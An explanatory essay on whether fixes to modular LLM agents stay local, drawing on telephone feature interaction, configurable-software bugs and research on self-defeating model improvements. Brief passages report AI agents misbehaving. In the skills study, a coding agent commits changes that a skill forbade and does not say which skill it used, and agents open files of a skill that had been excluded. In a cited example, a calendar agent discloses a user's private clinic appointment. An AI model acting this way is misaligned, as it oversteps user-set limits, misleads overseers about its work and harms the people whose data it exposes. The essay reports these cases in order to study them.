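# Do Behavioral Fixes Stay Local in Decomposed LLM Agent Systems?

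## What is a behavioral fix, and what would it mean for it to stay local?

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), a system trained to continue text, chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a database search or a payment service. OpenAI's *Building agents*, a guide for developers, defines an agent by its instructions, its guardrails and its access to tools. Developers usually write a decomposed agent, which is divided into parts, or modules, that each have a job. A module may be a file of instructions, a separate call to a model, a tool, a memory store or ordinary code. The prompts, tools, memory and control code together form the scaffold around the model.

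A behavioral fix is a change meant to correct something an agent does, such as replying too curtly or refunding orders it should not. The team changes one module and hopes the rest of the system behaves as before. How reasonable that hope is depends on where the boundaries between modules lie and on what "as before" means.

### One request through a shop assistant

A hypothetical agent answers customers of an online shop. Its tone prompt instructs the model to be friendly and brief. Its refund-policy prompt allows refunds within 30 days of delivery but excludes opened cosmetics. A tool router, a separate call to a smaller model, reads each message and picks a tool. A memory stores notes from earlier conversations.

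A customer writes that a kettle has arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The router picks the order lookup, and ordinary code runs it and finds one kettle, delivered three days ago. The code also fetches a note from memory that this customer wants refunds on a card, never as store credit. It then combines the tone prompt, the refund policy, the order, the note and the customer's message into one text and sends it to the main model. The model responds with a request to run the refund tool on this order. The code runs the tool, appends the result to the text and sends it back to the model, which writes the answer that the customer sees. OpenAI describes the same loop for tool calls in general.

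Suppose customers find the assistant curt, so someone adds "Do everything you can to leave the customer happy" to the tone prompt. The assistant stops being curt, but a week later it refunds a pair of shoes forty days after delivery, even though nobody has changed the refund policy. This is a regression, a behavior that was right before a change and is wrong after it. Telephone engineers, who encountered this kind of problem decades earlier, call it feature interaction.

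The accident is possible because the model processes all the text in a call together. This text is its context window, which is split into tokens (words or pieces of words). A mechanism called attention computes how strongly each token should bear on the others. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (September 2025), attention can relate every token to every other across the whole window, which makes n² pairs for n tokens. The same post recommends dividing a prompt into headed sections, but a heading is only more tokens. *Instruction Bleed* (Lin and Liu, 2026) calls it "a statistical hint, not a scope boundary". A model may well have learned to keep headed sections apart, but without a boundary there is no guarantee that it will. Lin and Liu concede that this does not prove that instructions in one section affect another in any particular agent.

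### Four ways of dividing an agent

The shop's tone and refund prompts are modules in one context window, which is a common way to build agents. In OpenClaw, one of four open-source agents that Lin and Liu survey, users combine a personality file, skill files and a file of orchestration rules. They can also add skills from more than 10,000 modules written by the community, and no single author reads through the combined result.

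The router relates to the main model differently, because the two are separate model calls in a chain. The router's output becomes input to the main model, so the router is upstream and the main model is downstream. Neither model reads the other's instructions. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, describes chains and routers as designs for work whose subtasks the developer knows in advance.

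Separate agents that exchange messages have more freedom. Each has its own context window, tools and loop. Anthropic describes sub-agents that may use tens of thousands of tokens on a search and return a summary of one or two thousand. This keeps the details of the search out of the lead agent's context window, but the lead agent then depends on free-form prose whose wording and emphasis can change whenever someone edits the sub-agent.

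The last design is ordinary code around a model, such as the lookup, the refund tool, and the loop that calls the model and runs what it requests. Code has fixed inputs and outputs, so a programmer can check it with ordinary tests. But much of what it returns goes into a context window as text, which the model has to interpret. Real agents mix these designs. The shop assistant already uses three of them, and would use all four if a separate agent handled refunds.

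### The kinds of fix

The shop's team edited a prompt, but they could have tried to stop the late refunds in other ways. They could have added examples, such as a correction patch, which adds wrong outputs and their corrected versions to one module's prompt without changing its instructions. They could have changed a tool, so that the order lookup returns the number of days since delivery and the model doesn't have to calculate it. They could have added a component, such as a checker that reads every refund request before the code runs it. Or they could have trained the model further, which would change its parameters for every module that calls it.

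Many repairs to LLM agents just get a program to run and are not behavioral fixes. *SelfHeal* (Islam, Raza and Wardat, 2026) collected 930 reported bugs in agents from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the Hugging Face forums and sorted the repairs into 23 patterns. On Stack Overflow, the most common pattern, at 13.1%, was adding an operation that the developer had left out, such as a retrieval step. Other patterns included installing a missing library and correcting an import. Only 5–7% of the fixes changed a prompt. That figure probably understates how often people edit prompts, since a developer whose agent is too curt has little reason to post a question about it.

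### Why engineers expect a fix to stay put

The expectation that a change will stay local is older than language models. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) wrote that people hoped modular programming would let them change one module drastically without changing the others. Parnas then showed that dividing a program into modules does not by itself make this possible.

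Parnas's example is a small program that prints an index of lines, in which each line appears once for every word in it, rotated so that the word comes first. Parnas divided the program in two ways. The conventional division has separate modules for reading, rotating, sorting, and printing the lines. All of these modules work directly on the lines in memory, so storing the lines differently means rewriting every module. In the alternative, only one module depends on the storage format, and the others call its functions to get a given character of a given word, so a change to the format affects only that module. Parnas called this information hiding, meaning that each module hides a design decision, ideally one that is likely to change, from all the others.

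Parnas also thought it "almost always incorrect" to start dividing a system from a flowchart. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, lists planners, tool routers and verifiers among the common modules, and these look a good deal like steps in a flowchart. The shop's two prompts are divided better, since tone and refund policy are decisions that a shop might well revise separately. But neither decision is hidden, because the model receives both prompts.

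This hope persists in recent agent engineering. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026) describes a hosted service with three components: a session (the log of events), a harness (the loop that calls the model and passes on its tool requests) and a sandbox where code runs. Each has an interface that lets engineers replace it "without disturbing the others". The design handles crashes and replacements as intended. If the sandbox's container dies, the harness receives an ordinary tool error and can start a new container.

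The same post also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as its context window filled, so the engineers added context resets to the harness. When they ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer did this, and the resets were unnecessary. The fix was in the harness, but it depended on a trait of one model, and a clean interface could not remove that dependence.

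*AgentsCAD* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system for adapting designs to 3D printing, states the belief most plainly. To modify the geometry parser, a developer changes only that agent and one configuration entry, "leaving the downstream reasoner and verifier untouched". Their code does stay the same, but the reasoner works on the output of earlier phases, and the system skips the verifier when the reasoner finds no printability concerns. A new parser could therefore stop the verifier from running.

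Parnas wanted to spare programmers from editing the other modules, whereas someone who fixes an agent wants those modules to behave as they did before. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) argues that well-designed software modules allow both, and that learned models rarely do because they have no explicit specification of what they should compute. Without one, neighboring modules have no fixed guarantee to rely on.

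Engineers have other reasons to divide an agent. OpenAI mentions the speed of parallel work and the ability to score each agent on its own task. The evidence that dividing an agent improves performance is mixed. *Decoupling Reasoning from Action* (Sompalle, 2026) compared an undivided GPT-4o agent with one split into planner, executor and memory, on 15 tasks per configuration. With few distractors, the undivided agent scored higher on all five measures of quality, though some of the gaps were slight. As the distractors rose from 6 to 25, the undivided agent's running time grew 3.24-fold and the divided agent's grew 1.38-fold, but the divided agent was still slower (260 seconds against 231). The study doesn't show whether a fix stays local, because it compared finished designs and did not test how repairing one part of a design affects the rest.

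### Two senses of "local"

In the strong sense, a fix is local if every other module still gives the same output for the same input. Ordinary code can meet that standard, but a module that calls a model can't strictly meet it, because a model may answer the same question differently the second time. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites earlier work on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which repeated runs of the same version disagreed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. The strictest standard such a module can meet is to keep the same distribution of outputs for each input.

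In the weak sense, a fix is local if no other measured behavior of the whole agent gets worse by more than a stated tolerance. This covers only the behaviors that are measured. For example, a shop that scores only its agent's tone and handling of refunds won't learn whether a fix made the agent's memory notes worse.

Strong locality does not guarantee weak locality, because it only requires the other components to behave the same for the same input, and a fix can change the input they receive. Suppose the shop rewrites its router, and the new router sometimes looks up the customer's latest order when the message concerns an older one. Given any particular order record, the main model does exactly what it did before, so the fix is local in the strong sense, but customers get refunds for the wrong items. In a chain of separate calls, strong locality is almost automatic but does little to ensure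 weak locality. In a shared context window, even strong locality is uncertain, because the model reads the tone prompt every time it applies the refund policy.

Some fixes are meant to change behavior elsewhere in the system, which is intended propagation. For example, if the router begins to put the order number in its query, the lookup returns a better record and the reply improves. Spillover is a change, good or bad, in a behavior that the team did not intend to change. Because it is easy to revise intentions after seeing the results, the team should write down which behaviors it intends to change before making the edit. A local fix corrects its target and leaves the other measured behaviors unchanged within the tolerance. If the warmer tone prompt also made refund decisions much more accurate, it would pass the weak test but would still have spilled over.

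### Measuring spillover

Ge and colleagues observe that an altered skill may fix one run of an agent and disrupt another, so the case that prompted the complaint is not enough to judge by. The team needs a set of inputs, and a score for each behavior on each input before and after the edit. The spillover on behavior *i* from an edit *e* is then the average change:

Δᵢ(e) = mean over inputs x of [ sᵢ(x, after e) − sᵢ(x, before e) ]

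Here sᵢ(x) is the score for behavior *i* on input *x*. The formula is essentially Lin and Liu's, which they then applied to a working agent. In the shop, *e* is the new line in the tone prompt and *i* is the correct use of the refund policy, which a grader scores from 0 to 10. The five cases are invented.

| Case | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked kettle, 3 days after delivery | 9 | 9 | 0 |
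| Unworn shoes, 40 days after delivery | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| Opened face cream | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Parcel that never arrived | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Gift without an order number | 8 | 7 | −1 |

The differences sum to −4, so the spillover is −0.8 of a point.

This is a paired comparison because each case is compared with itself before and after the edit. Some requests are hard both times, and subtraction removes that source of noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing whenever two systems answer the same questions. The standard error, which measures how far chance might have moved the average, is the standard deviation of the differences (1.48) divided by the square root of the number of cases, or 0.66. Treating the two columns as unrelated would give 0.84.

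A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average, here from −2.1 to +0.5. If the experiment were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals built this way should contain the true value. This interval includes zero, so these five cases do not rule out that the edit had no effect on refunds. They also do not show that the fix was local. With a tolerance of half a point, that would require the whole interval to lie above −0.5, and it extends down to −2.1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formula badly understates uncertainty on small test sets, so even this interval is too narrow. The textbook correction for small samples (Student's t) widens it to −2.6 to +1.0.

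Kaplan adds a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. The difference should be zero, so any measured difference is noise. When the method detects no change after a real edit, it also gives the size of the largest change it could have missed.

Cohen's d expresses a shift relative to its scatter. For paired scores, *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* gives one version as the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. In the shop that is −0.8 / 1.48, or −0.54, which by convention is a medium effect. d can be large even when the harm is small. If every case lost about a hundredth of a point, d would be enormous because the losses barely vary, but customers would not notice them.

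Averages can also hide a change. If an edit lowers one customer's score by three points and raises another's by three, the spillover is zero by the formula above. The same thing happens when a team combines different behaviors into one score. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found clear shifts in two of seven dimensions of behavior, while the overall score did not change.

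## What did telephone engineers learn about features that work alone and fail together?

Telephone companies became able to offer features in the 1960s, when computers took control of the switches that connect calls. A feature adds something to the basic service of connecting two telephones, such as forwarding a call or taking a message. The AT&T researcher Zave (1999) writes in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* that features are popular because they are easy to add and change, and because customers can subscribe to just the ones they need. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002) explain in their review of the field, *Feature interaction*, that different developers add features at different times, usually after testing each one in isolation.

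Telephone engineers kept finding features that worked alone but misbehaved together. According to *About Feature Interaction*, a reading list on AT&T's work, the industry has recognized this as an important problem since the early 1980s. Switching systems had accumulated many features. Bredereke (2002), in *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements*, counts hundreds in a system, and Atlee (2015), in *Feature Modularity*, counts more than a thousand.

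### A base, some features and a plus sign

Zave writes such a system as B + F1 + F2 + …, where B is the basic service and each F is a feature. The plus sign is a composition operator, the rule for combining the features. For example, it determines which feature handles an incoming call first and what happens when two features could both act. Two systems with the same B, F1 and F2 can therefore behave differently if their operators differ.

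Suppose Bob subscribes to call waiting, which plays a tone when a second call arrives, and to call forwarding on busy, which sends that second call to another number. Alice calls and Bob answers, which triggers neither feature. Then Carol calls while Bob is still talking, which triggers both. The switch can play the tone or forward the call, but either choice keeps the other feature from working. Each feature's description is correct for that feature alone, but neither covers what happens when the other is present, so the rule for combining them has to determine what the switch does.

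The trouble is harder to find when the features belong to different people. In an example from Calder and colleagues, one subscriber, here called Alice, has originating call screening, which blocks calls from her telephone to the numbers on a list that includes Carol's. Bob forwards his calls to Carol when he is busy. When Alice dials Bob, the screening feature doesn't find his number on the list and lets the call through. Bob is busy, so his forwarding feature redirects Alice's call to Carol, whose telephone rings. Both features did what their developers intended, possibly in different parts of the network.

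Changing the order so that screening checks the number where the call will finally arrive fixes one problem but creates another. Bredereke shows this with one telephone line that has both features. In the original order, a teenager whose parents have blocked a number can forward the line to that number and then call home to reach it. Reversing the order prevents this. But if a subscriber has blocked long-distance calls and then forwards incoming calls to a friend in the next town, the screening feature blocks every one of them.

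Bredereke traces both failures to an assumption nobody had written down. Forwarding changed what "the called person" means, while screening still relied on the old meaning. Bredereke proposes defining screening in terms of the new concept and, more generally, applying Parnas's information hiding to requirements as well as code.

### The formal definition

Calder and colleagues give the idea a precise form. Let φ1 be a property that feature F1 should have, and φ2 a property that F2 should have. Write ⊨ for "satisfies", ⊕ for the combination of two features and ∧ for "and". Each feature passes its own test:

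F1 ⊨ φ1 and F2 ⊨ φ2

The features interact if the combination fails the joint test, that is, if F1 ⊕ F2 ⊨ φ1 ∧ φ2 is false.

In the screening example, F1 is Alice's screening, and φ1 is "no call from Alice's telephone connects to Carol". F2 is Bob's forwarding, and φ2 is "every call to Bob while he is busy goes to Carol". With screening alone, calls are not redirected from the number Alice dials, so φ1 holds. With forwarding alone, φ2 holds. If Alice calls Bob while he is busy, φ2 requires the call to reach Carol and φ1 forbids it, so the features interact. No order of processing can satisfy both properties, so someone has to decide which one takes priority.

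Whether two features count as interacting depends on how the engineer words the properties. If φ1 were only "Alice cannot dial Carol's number", the forwarded call would satisfy both properties and there would be no interaction under the definition, though whoever put Carol on the list might well disagree. Calder and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the details of the properties. The weak sense of "local" is similarly limited by what a team measures.

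### Interactions that engineers want

Zave thinks that not every feature interaction is bad, although most of the literature assumes that all of them are. The main example is a family of features called busy treatments, which determine what happens when the person called is already on another call. One might forward the call, another might interrupt the person called, and a third might offer voice mail. Each treatment has an action, a condition and a priority. The operator that composes the treatments performs only the action of the highest-priority one whose condition holds.

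If two treatments, B1 and B2, both qualify and B2 has the higher priority, B1 does nothing, even though its description requires it to act. This is an interaction by the formal definition, but it is what the designers wanted. The priority rule also lets them add B2 without editing B1. Otherwise, they would have to change B1's condition from E1 to "E1 and not E2", and change it again for every later treatment that should take precedence. The same rule would settle Bob's conflict between call waiting and forwarding.

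Whether an interaction is wanted can also depend on facts that the switch doesn't have. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Bob is Alice's secretary and is working at Carol's desk, Alice's calls should follow him there. If Bob is on vacation with his secretary, Carol, taking his calls, and Alice is borrowing his office, Alice's calls should stop at Bob's telephone. The settings are the same in both cases, so checking them alone can't distinguish the wanted interaction from the unwanted one.

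### Why features collide

Among the causes Zave lists, features may treat the same condition differently, as call waiting and call forwarding do, and people may use their features to pursue conflicting goals. For example, a caller who hides their number and a recipient who pays to see it cannot both get what they want. Bredereke notes that even TINA, a newly designed telephone architecture, had no mechanism for such cases.

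Some features make exceptions to a more general one. Zave describes a subscriber who turns on Quiet Time, which disconnects callers who say their call is not urgent. As an exception, the subscriber also sets up forwarding for one caller who should always get through. If Quiet Time acts first, the switch disconnects that caller.

Features also share resources, such as the voice channel to a user. For example, when a conference server calls Alice, her Find Me feature plays an announcement asking the caller to wait while it locates her. The server treats the announcement as a person answering, prompts for a PIN and hangs up before Alice can reach a telephone.

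Other collisions come from signals with more than one meaning. A telephone has only twelve buttons, a hook switch and a few tones, and hundreds of features have to share them. A traveler who uses a credit-card calling service to check her voice mail must press "#" to identify herself, but pressing "#" also tells the calling service to end the call. Bredereke once subscribed to a card service that avoided this by reacting only when the customer held the button for two seconds. This was arguably a local fix, but if many features did the same, customers would lose track of how long to press.

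### The remedies and how they fared

Engineers first tried to find interactions before customers did. Filtering is a low-effort way to start. Engineers describe each feature roughly, discard the combinations that are unlikely to interact, and save detailed analysis for the rest. Calder and colleagues found that filtering was the preferred framework among software-engineering approaches. They also found that many researchers had come to accept that automated tools were useful only for directing a thorough manual analysis.

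Formal detection applies the definition directly. Engineers describe the features and their properties mathematically, and a program checks whether the combination satisfies every property. Writing the descriptions was useful in itself because it forced people to state their assumptions. But the number of possible states grew so fast that only a few projects could check them all. A new feature also nearly always required a change to the original service, so a property that had held before might fail afterwards without this being a fault.

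Another approach detects interactions while a call is in progress. Marples and Magill designed a feature manager, a program that watches the messages in the network and treats it as an interaction whenever more than one feature tries to handle the same event. The manager tries out possible outcomes, undoes them and picks one by a simple order of precedence. It needs no advance knowledge of the features, which helps when competing companies supply them, but this also leaves it with little information for choosing well. Many run-time systems resolved interactions by ending the call, which Calder and colleagues thought defensible because a single call costs so little.

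Calder and colleagues' table of software-engineering techniques has 18 entries, of which four had results at industrial scale and five had no experimental results. The papers on complete development processes reported no experiments either. For run-time methods, Calder and colleagues knew of only two industrial implementations. Most tests of formal and run-time methods used interactions that the researchers already knew about. The field's detection contests were among the exceptions, and Calder and colleagues credit them with turning up unexpected interactions. Six teams entered the contest described in *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000), which set them ten features and later added two more.

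They considered the pessimistic answer, "We have failed thus far", but judged the true picture to be more complex. The formal work had explained why the problem is hard. Companies also had commercial reasons not to discuss their methods, so the thin published evidence is a poor guide to what the industry used.

The remedy with the best record of use changes how features are combined. Michael Jackson and Zave conceived it in 1996 and called it Distributed Feature Composition (DFC). Each feature is a box, and for each call a router assembles a chain of boxes that the call passes through in order. A box can change, redirect or stop the call, and it works without information about the other boxes. Atlee lists as advantages that two features never react to the same event at once and that their order in the chain sets their priority. The drawback is that the order of the boxes resolves conflicts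 only implicitly. Bredereke adds that features in DFC cannot build on one another in an organized way, and that its concept of a telephone number does not distinguish a person from a device.

AT&T put DFC into service after the review appeared. According to the project's own page, *Distributed Feature Composition*, the team delivered eleven advanced features in two months for a trial of CallVantage, an internet telephone service that eventually served 100,000 customers. A later teleconferencing system carried millions of user minutes each working day. Engineers can evidently build large systems around an explicit composition rule. But the page doesn't compare these systems with one built differently, so we can't tell from it how many bad interactions the rule prevented.

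### How often do features interact in real systems?

Outside telephony, some feature interactions have caused physical harm. Atlee describes the 2010 Toyota Prius, in which one braking system recovered energy for the battery and another kept the wheels from locking. After the anti-lock system acted, the braking force dropped and the car took longer to stop. Atlee cites 62 reported crashes and 12 injuries.

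Better counts come from configurable software, whose users choose features before they build the program. In *Variability Bugs in Highly-Configurable Systems*, Abal, Melo and colleagues (2017) studied 98 bugs that occur only in some configurations, taken from the repair histories of the Linux kernel, the Apache web server, the BusyBox utilities and the Marlin firmware for 3D printers. Of these bugs, 57 depended on two or more features, including 35 of the 43 in Linux. In 30 of the Linux bugs, at least one feature involved was defined in a different subsystem from the one where the bug occurred, although most Linux developers work on a single subsystem. Removing a feature can also break a system, since 45 of the 98 bugs, including some of the 57, appeared only when one particular feature was switched off.

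One of the Linux bugs seems to have resulted from an earlier fix. A developer had stopped a build error by making a device driver depend on another feature. The new dependency had side effects, and another developer later removed it while repairing a faulty pointer in the same driver. The second developer said the right way to stop the build error was to change a single variable declaration.

These counts don't give the rate at which features interact, because Abal and colleagues chose the bugs by hand for their variety. Mordahl, in *Toward Detection and Characterization of Variability Bugs in Configurable C Software*, searched more systematically, running three bug detectors on 1,000 configurations of each of two smaller programs. Of 64 bugs that depended on the configuration, only 16 needed two or more features. One program had simpler interactions than the other, and Mordahl suggests that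 this difference comes from how independent each program's features are. If so, a designer has some control over how often features interact, and no single rate will hold for all systems.

### How far the comparison carries

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that the idea "applies directly to AI agents", whose risks come more from combinations of tools and data than from single tool calls. Its example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user books an appointment at a sexual health clinic that clashes with a meeting. Each tool works correctly, but the agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. The example is an illustration, and the paper tests its safeguards in a formal model rather than on a running agent.

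*One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites the feature-interaction literature and reports measurements that come close to that literature's formal test. It studied skills, which are folders of instructions that a coding agent can load when a task calls for them. The researchers took 312 pairs of skills that do the same job and ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with one skill installed and then with both. The properties they used were the skill's core functions, meaning requirements that a capable model would not meet without the skill.

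Adding the similar skill cut use of the original by 19.9 percentage points. The agent completed as many tasks as before, but the share of core functions it fulfilled, among those that only the original skill required, fell by 5.6 points (95% interval 3.8 to 7.3). In one case, the original skill forbade any change to the project's version history. The agent used the similar skill instead, committed the work and did not mention which skill it had used.

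The analogy is weakest in how features are combined. Telephone engineers could write a priority rule and rely on the switch to follow it. In Claude Code, a user's personal skill overrides a project skill with the same name. The program left the project's skill off the list in all 243 runs that tested this rule, but the models still opened its files in 29.2% of them. Claude Code has no rule for skills with different names, so the model chooses from short descriptions. Yan and colleagues added a rule in ordinary code that refused the agent's first attempt to open the similar skill. The model switched to the original in 96% of the 179 cases where this happened, and the lost functions came back. A composition rule can therefore work in an agent if code enforces it at a point where code has control.

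Code loses that control once both texts are in the context window. *One Skill Takes Over* (2026) reports that a model with two skills loaded followed one and ignored the other, including rules that conflicted with nothing. When the researchers merged the skills into one file, the same model followed both. The skills were therefore compatible, unlike the properties in the case of Alice and Carol, which no system could have satisfied together. But fixing the failure meant giving up the separation between the modules. *SkillFusion* (2026) argues that placing skills one after another leaves the model to reconcile them, and instead proposes a separate agent that settles priorities and removes duplicates beforehand.

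Telephone features also had specifications, which prompt modules usually lack. Yan and colleagues had to derive their checks from each skill's prose. The difference is only one of degree, because Calder and colleagues describe working telephone systems as notoriously poorly documented, and Atlee quotes Zave as unable to think of "a single interesting assertion" that would hold with every feature of the public network installed. A clean interface does not replace a missing specification. Calder and colleagues warn that standardizing the form of messages between components does not prevent interactions, because the components must also agree on what the messages mean. The same warning applies to an agent's tools, whose definitions list the names and types of their inputs.

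A telephone feature normally affects a call only when its condition holds, but a model reads every module in its context window, relevant or not. Yan and colleagues tested the effect of this by adding an unrelated skill, which the agent used in only 3% of runs. Use of the original skill still fell by 5.9 points, although the agent fulfilled about as many of its core functions as before.

The way modules combine can change even when every module stays the same, because in an agent it depends largely on the model. When Haiku 4.5, a small model, opened the similar skill first, it fulfilled 22.1 points fewer of the functions that only the original skill required. The larger Opus 5 often read both skills, and the order made no difference for it. A team that replaces one model with the other therefore changes which of its modules interact, without editing any of them.

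## Can improving one learned component make the whole system worse?

Unlike telephone features, which followed rules written by engineers, many components of a machine-learning system are models that learned their behavior from data, often including the output of other models. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015), describes a maintenance problem called entanglement, which it sums up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input shift, a model may come to weigh all its other inputs differently. A change to the training data or a learning setting can have the same effect.

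Correcting one model can make the whole system worse if another model has learned to compensate for its error. Suppose one model predicts how likely a shopper is to click on an ad but always reports twice the true probability, and a second model, which sets ad prices, has in effect learned to halve that number. If the first model's owners fix it without warning, the second model will keep halving the number and set every price too low. Sculley and colleagues describe such unannounced corrections in general terms. They also warn that when models are chained so that each learns to correct the one before it, improving any one of them may make the whole system less accurate. Their paper draws on experience and reports no experiments.

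The pricing model would recover once its owners retrained it. But in *Fixes That Fail* (2021), Wu and colleagues showed that such harm can outlast retraining. The paper predates LLM agents, but its theory does not depend on what kind of model the system contains.

### Self-defeating improvements

Wu and colleagues describe a system as a directed graph with no loops. Each node is a model, and each arrow carries one model's output into another model's input. Every model has its own fixed test, on which a lower loss (a measure of error) means a better model. Teams train the models separately, sometimes because they have no choice, as when a cloud provider owns one model or thousands of models are downstream of another.

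Replacing an upstream model with a version that does better on its own test is a self-defeating improvement if at least one downstream model then does worse than it used to, even after the owners of all the downstream models retrain them by the same method as before.

Teams that build LLM agents usually skip the retraining. When the shop rewrites its router, it leaves the main model's parameters and prompt unchanged. An agent is therefore exposed both to self-defeating improvements and to failures like the one in ad pricing, which retraining would have fixed.

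### Where the extra error comes from

In the simplest system, one upstream model feeds one downstream model. Wu and colleagues split the downstream model's error into parts by comparing four levels of expected loss, shown here with invented numbers.

| Expected loss on the downstream task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| L₁: the best possible with any upstream model | 2% | 2% |
| L₂: the best possible with this upstream model | 5% | 4% |
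| L₃: the best within the family of downstream models that the team can train | 6% | 9% |
| L₄: the downstream model that the team actually trained | 8% | 10% |

The gap between the actual loss and the best possible one is the sum of three smaller gaps, because L₂ and L₃ cancel:

L₄ − L₁ = (L₂ − L₁) + (L₃ − L₂) + (L₄ − L₃)

These gaps are, in order, the upstream error, the downstream approximation error and the downstream estimation error. None of them can be negative. Since L₁ does not depend on the upstream model, L₄ can rise only if at least one gap grows. In the table, the better upstream model cuts the upstream error from 3 points to 2 and the estimation error from 2 to 1, but the approximation error grows from 1 to 5, so the system gets worse.

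The upstream error can grow when the upstream test rewards something that the downstream task doesn't need. For example, an image model may get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs alike, which makes it useless to a downstream model that identifies breeds.

The approximation error grows when the downstream model is too simple to use the better output. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an upstream model that predicts each example's position on a plane and a downstream model that separates two classes with a straight line. Improving the upstream model brings its predicted positions closer to the truth, but a straight line no longer separates the classes well.

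The estimation error grows when the team has too little data to find the best downstream model. In another illustration, the downstream model separates the classes with a curve learned from only six examples. After the upstream improvement, a good curve still exists, but it is more complicated, and six examples are not enough to find it.

If an agent's downstream module stays frozen, the "family" contains only that module. The estimation error is then zero, so any loss beyond the upstream error is approximation error. For example, a router that starts sending longer, more precise queries could cause such a loss if the next module's prompt was written for short ones.

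### Errors that cancel

When two upstream models feed the same downstream model, part of the upstream error depends on how well the two upstream models fit each other. Wu and colleagues call this part the compatibility error. The best model to pair with a given model depends on the mistakes the given model makes, so correcting those mistakes can make the existing pairing a poor fit.

Suppose the shop forecasts delivery times by adding one model's estimate of packing time to another model's estimate of shipping time. Half of its parcels are small and half are bulky.

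| Days | Small parcel | Bulky parcel |
|---|---|---|
| True packing + shipping | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| Estimates before the fix | 2 + 4 = 6 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Estimates after the fix | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

The packing model wrongly adds a day for bulky parcels, and the shipping model misses the extra day that the carrier needs for them, so the total is always right. Correcting the packing model reduces its average error from half a day to zero, but makes the forecast for bulky parcels a day short. Retraining the final step can't fix this, because it receives a 2 and a 4 for every parcel and can't distinguish the bulky ones. Its forecasts will be wrong by at least half a day on average. The shop has to correct the shipping model too.

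Voting can fail in a similar way. As Sculley and colleagues point out, a group of models often works well because its members make unrelated errors. Suppose three models vote on ten cases. Model A is wrong on cases 1, 2 and 3, model B on 4 and 5, and model C on 6 and 7, so the majority is right every time. A new version of A that is wrong only on cases 4 and 6 is more accurate, but the majority now gets both cases wrong.

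### The experiment on cars and pedestrians

Wu and colleagues tested their theory on a vision system like one a self-driving car might use. A model compares pictures from two side-by-side cameras and estimates the disparity of each point, which is how far it shifts between the pictures. Near objects shift more than distant ones, so ordinary code can turn the disparities into a three-dimensional point cloud. One detector then looks for cars in the cloud and another looks for pedestrians.

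The researchers trained the old version of the disparity model to minimize depth errors and the new version to minimize disparity errors. The new version was better by the measure they used, average disparity error, at 1.21 against 1.28. They tried two detector designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on KITTI, a standard set of driving scenes. The scores below are average precision in three dimensions, where 100 is perfect.

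| What the detector looks for | Design | Old disparity model | New disparity model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars | Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians | Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians | Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, trained on near ones only | Point-RCNN | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, trained on near ones only | Frustum PointNet | 44.10 | 46.14 |

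The car detectors lost about a point each. Wu and colleagues attribute this to upstream error. The new disparity model was more accurate within 20 meters but less accurate beyond that, and most cars are far away.

That can't explain the pedestrian results, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 meters, where the new model was better. But the detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose point clouds had probably become noisier. When the researchers trained them on near pedestrians only, both designs scored higher with the new disparity model than with the old one. The problem was therefore in how the downstream detectors were trained. Even with both changes, the Point-RCNN system scored 34.20, slightly below the 34.42 it had scored before either change.

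The losses on cars are small and reported without error bars, so they may partly be noise. The 6.8-point loss on pedestrians is harder to dismiss. Whether the new disparity model counts as an improvement also depends on the test. A team that judged the model by depth errors, which the old version was trained on, might never have preferred the new one.

### Repairing an image captioner by hand

An earlier study, *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016), measured the effects of fixes when the downstream models stay unchanged, which is closer to the situation in an agent. It examined a system that captions photographs. A visual detector lists words for what is in the picture, a language model composes 500 captions from those words without seeing the picture, and a reranker picks the best one. The researchers paid online workers to correct each component's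 output by hand instead of building better components. They fed the corrected output back into the system and asked workers to judge the final captions for 1,000 images.

| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting each component on its own improved the system, and the separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points gained by correcting everything. On average, the fixes therefore interfered with one another very little. The system's designers had expected the visual detector to matter more than the reranker. Later experiments on routers address the separate question of whether to fix the module that made the mistake.

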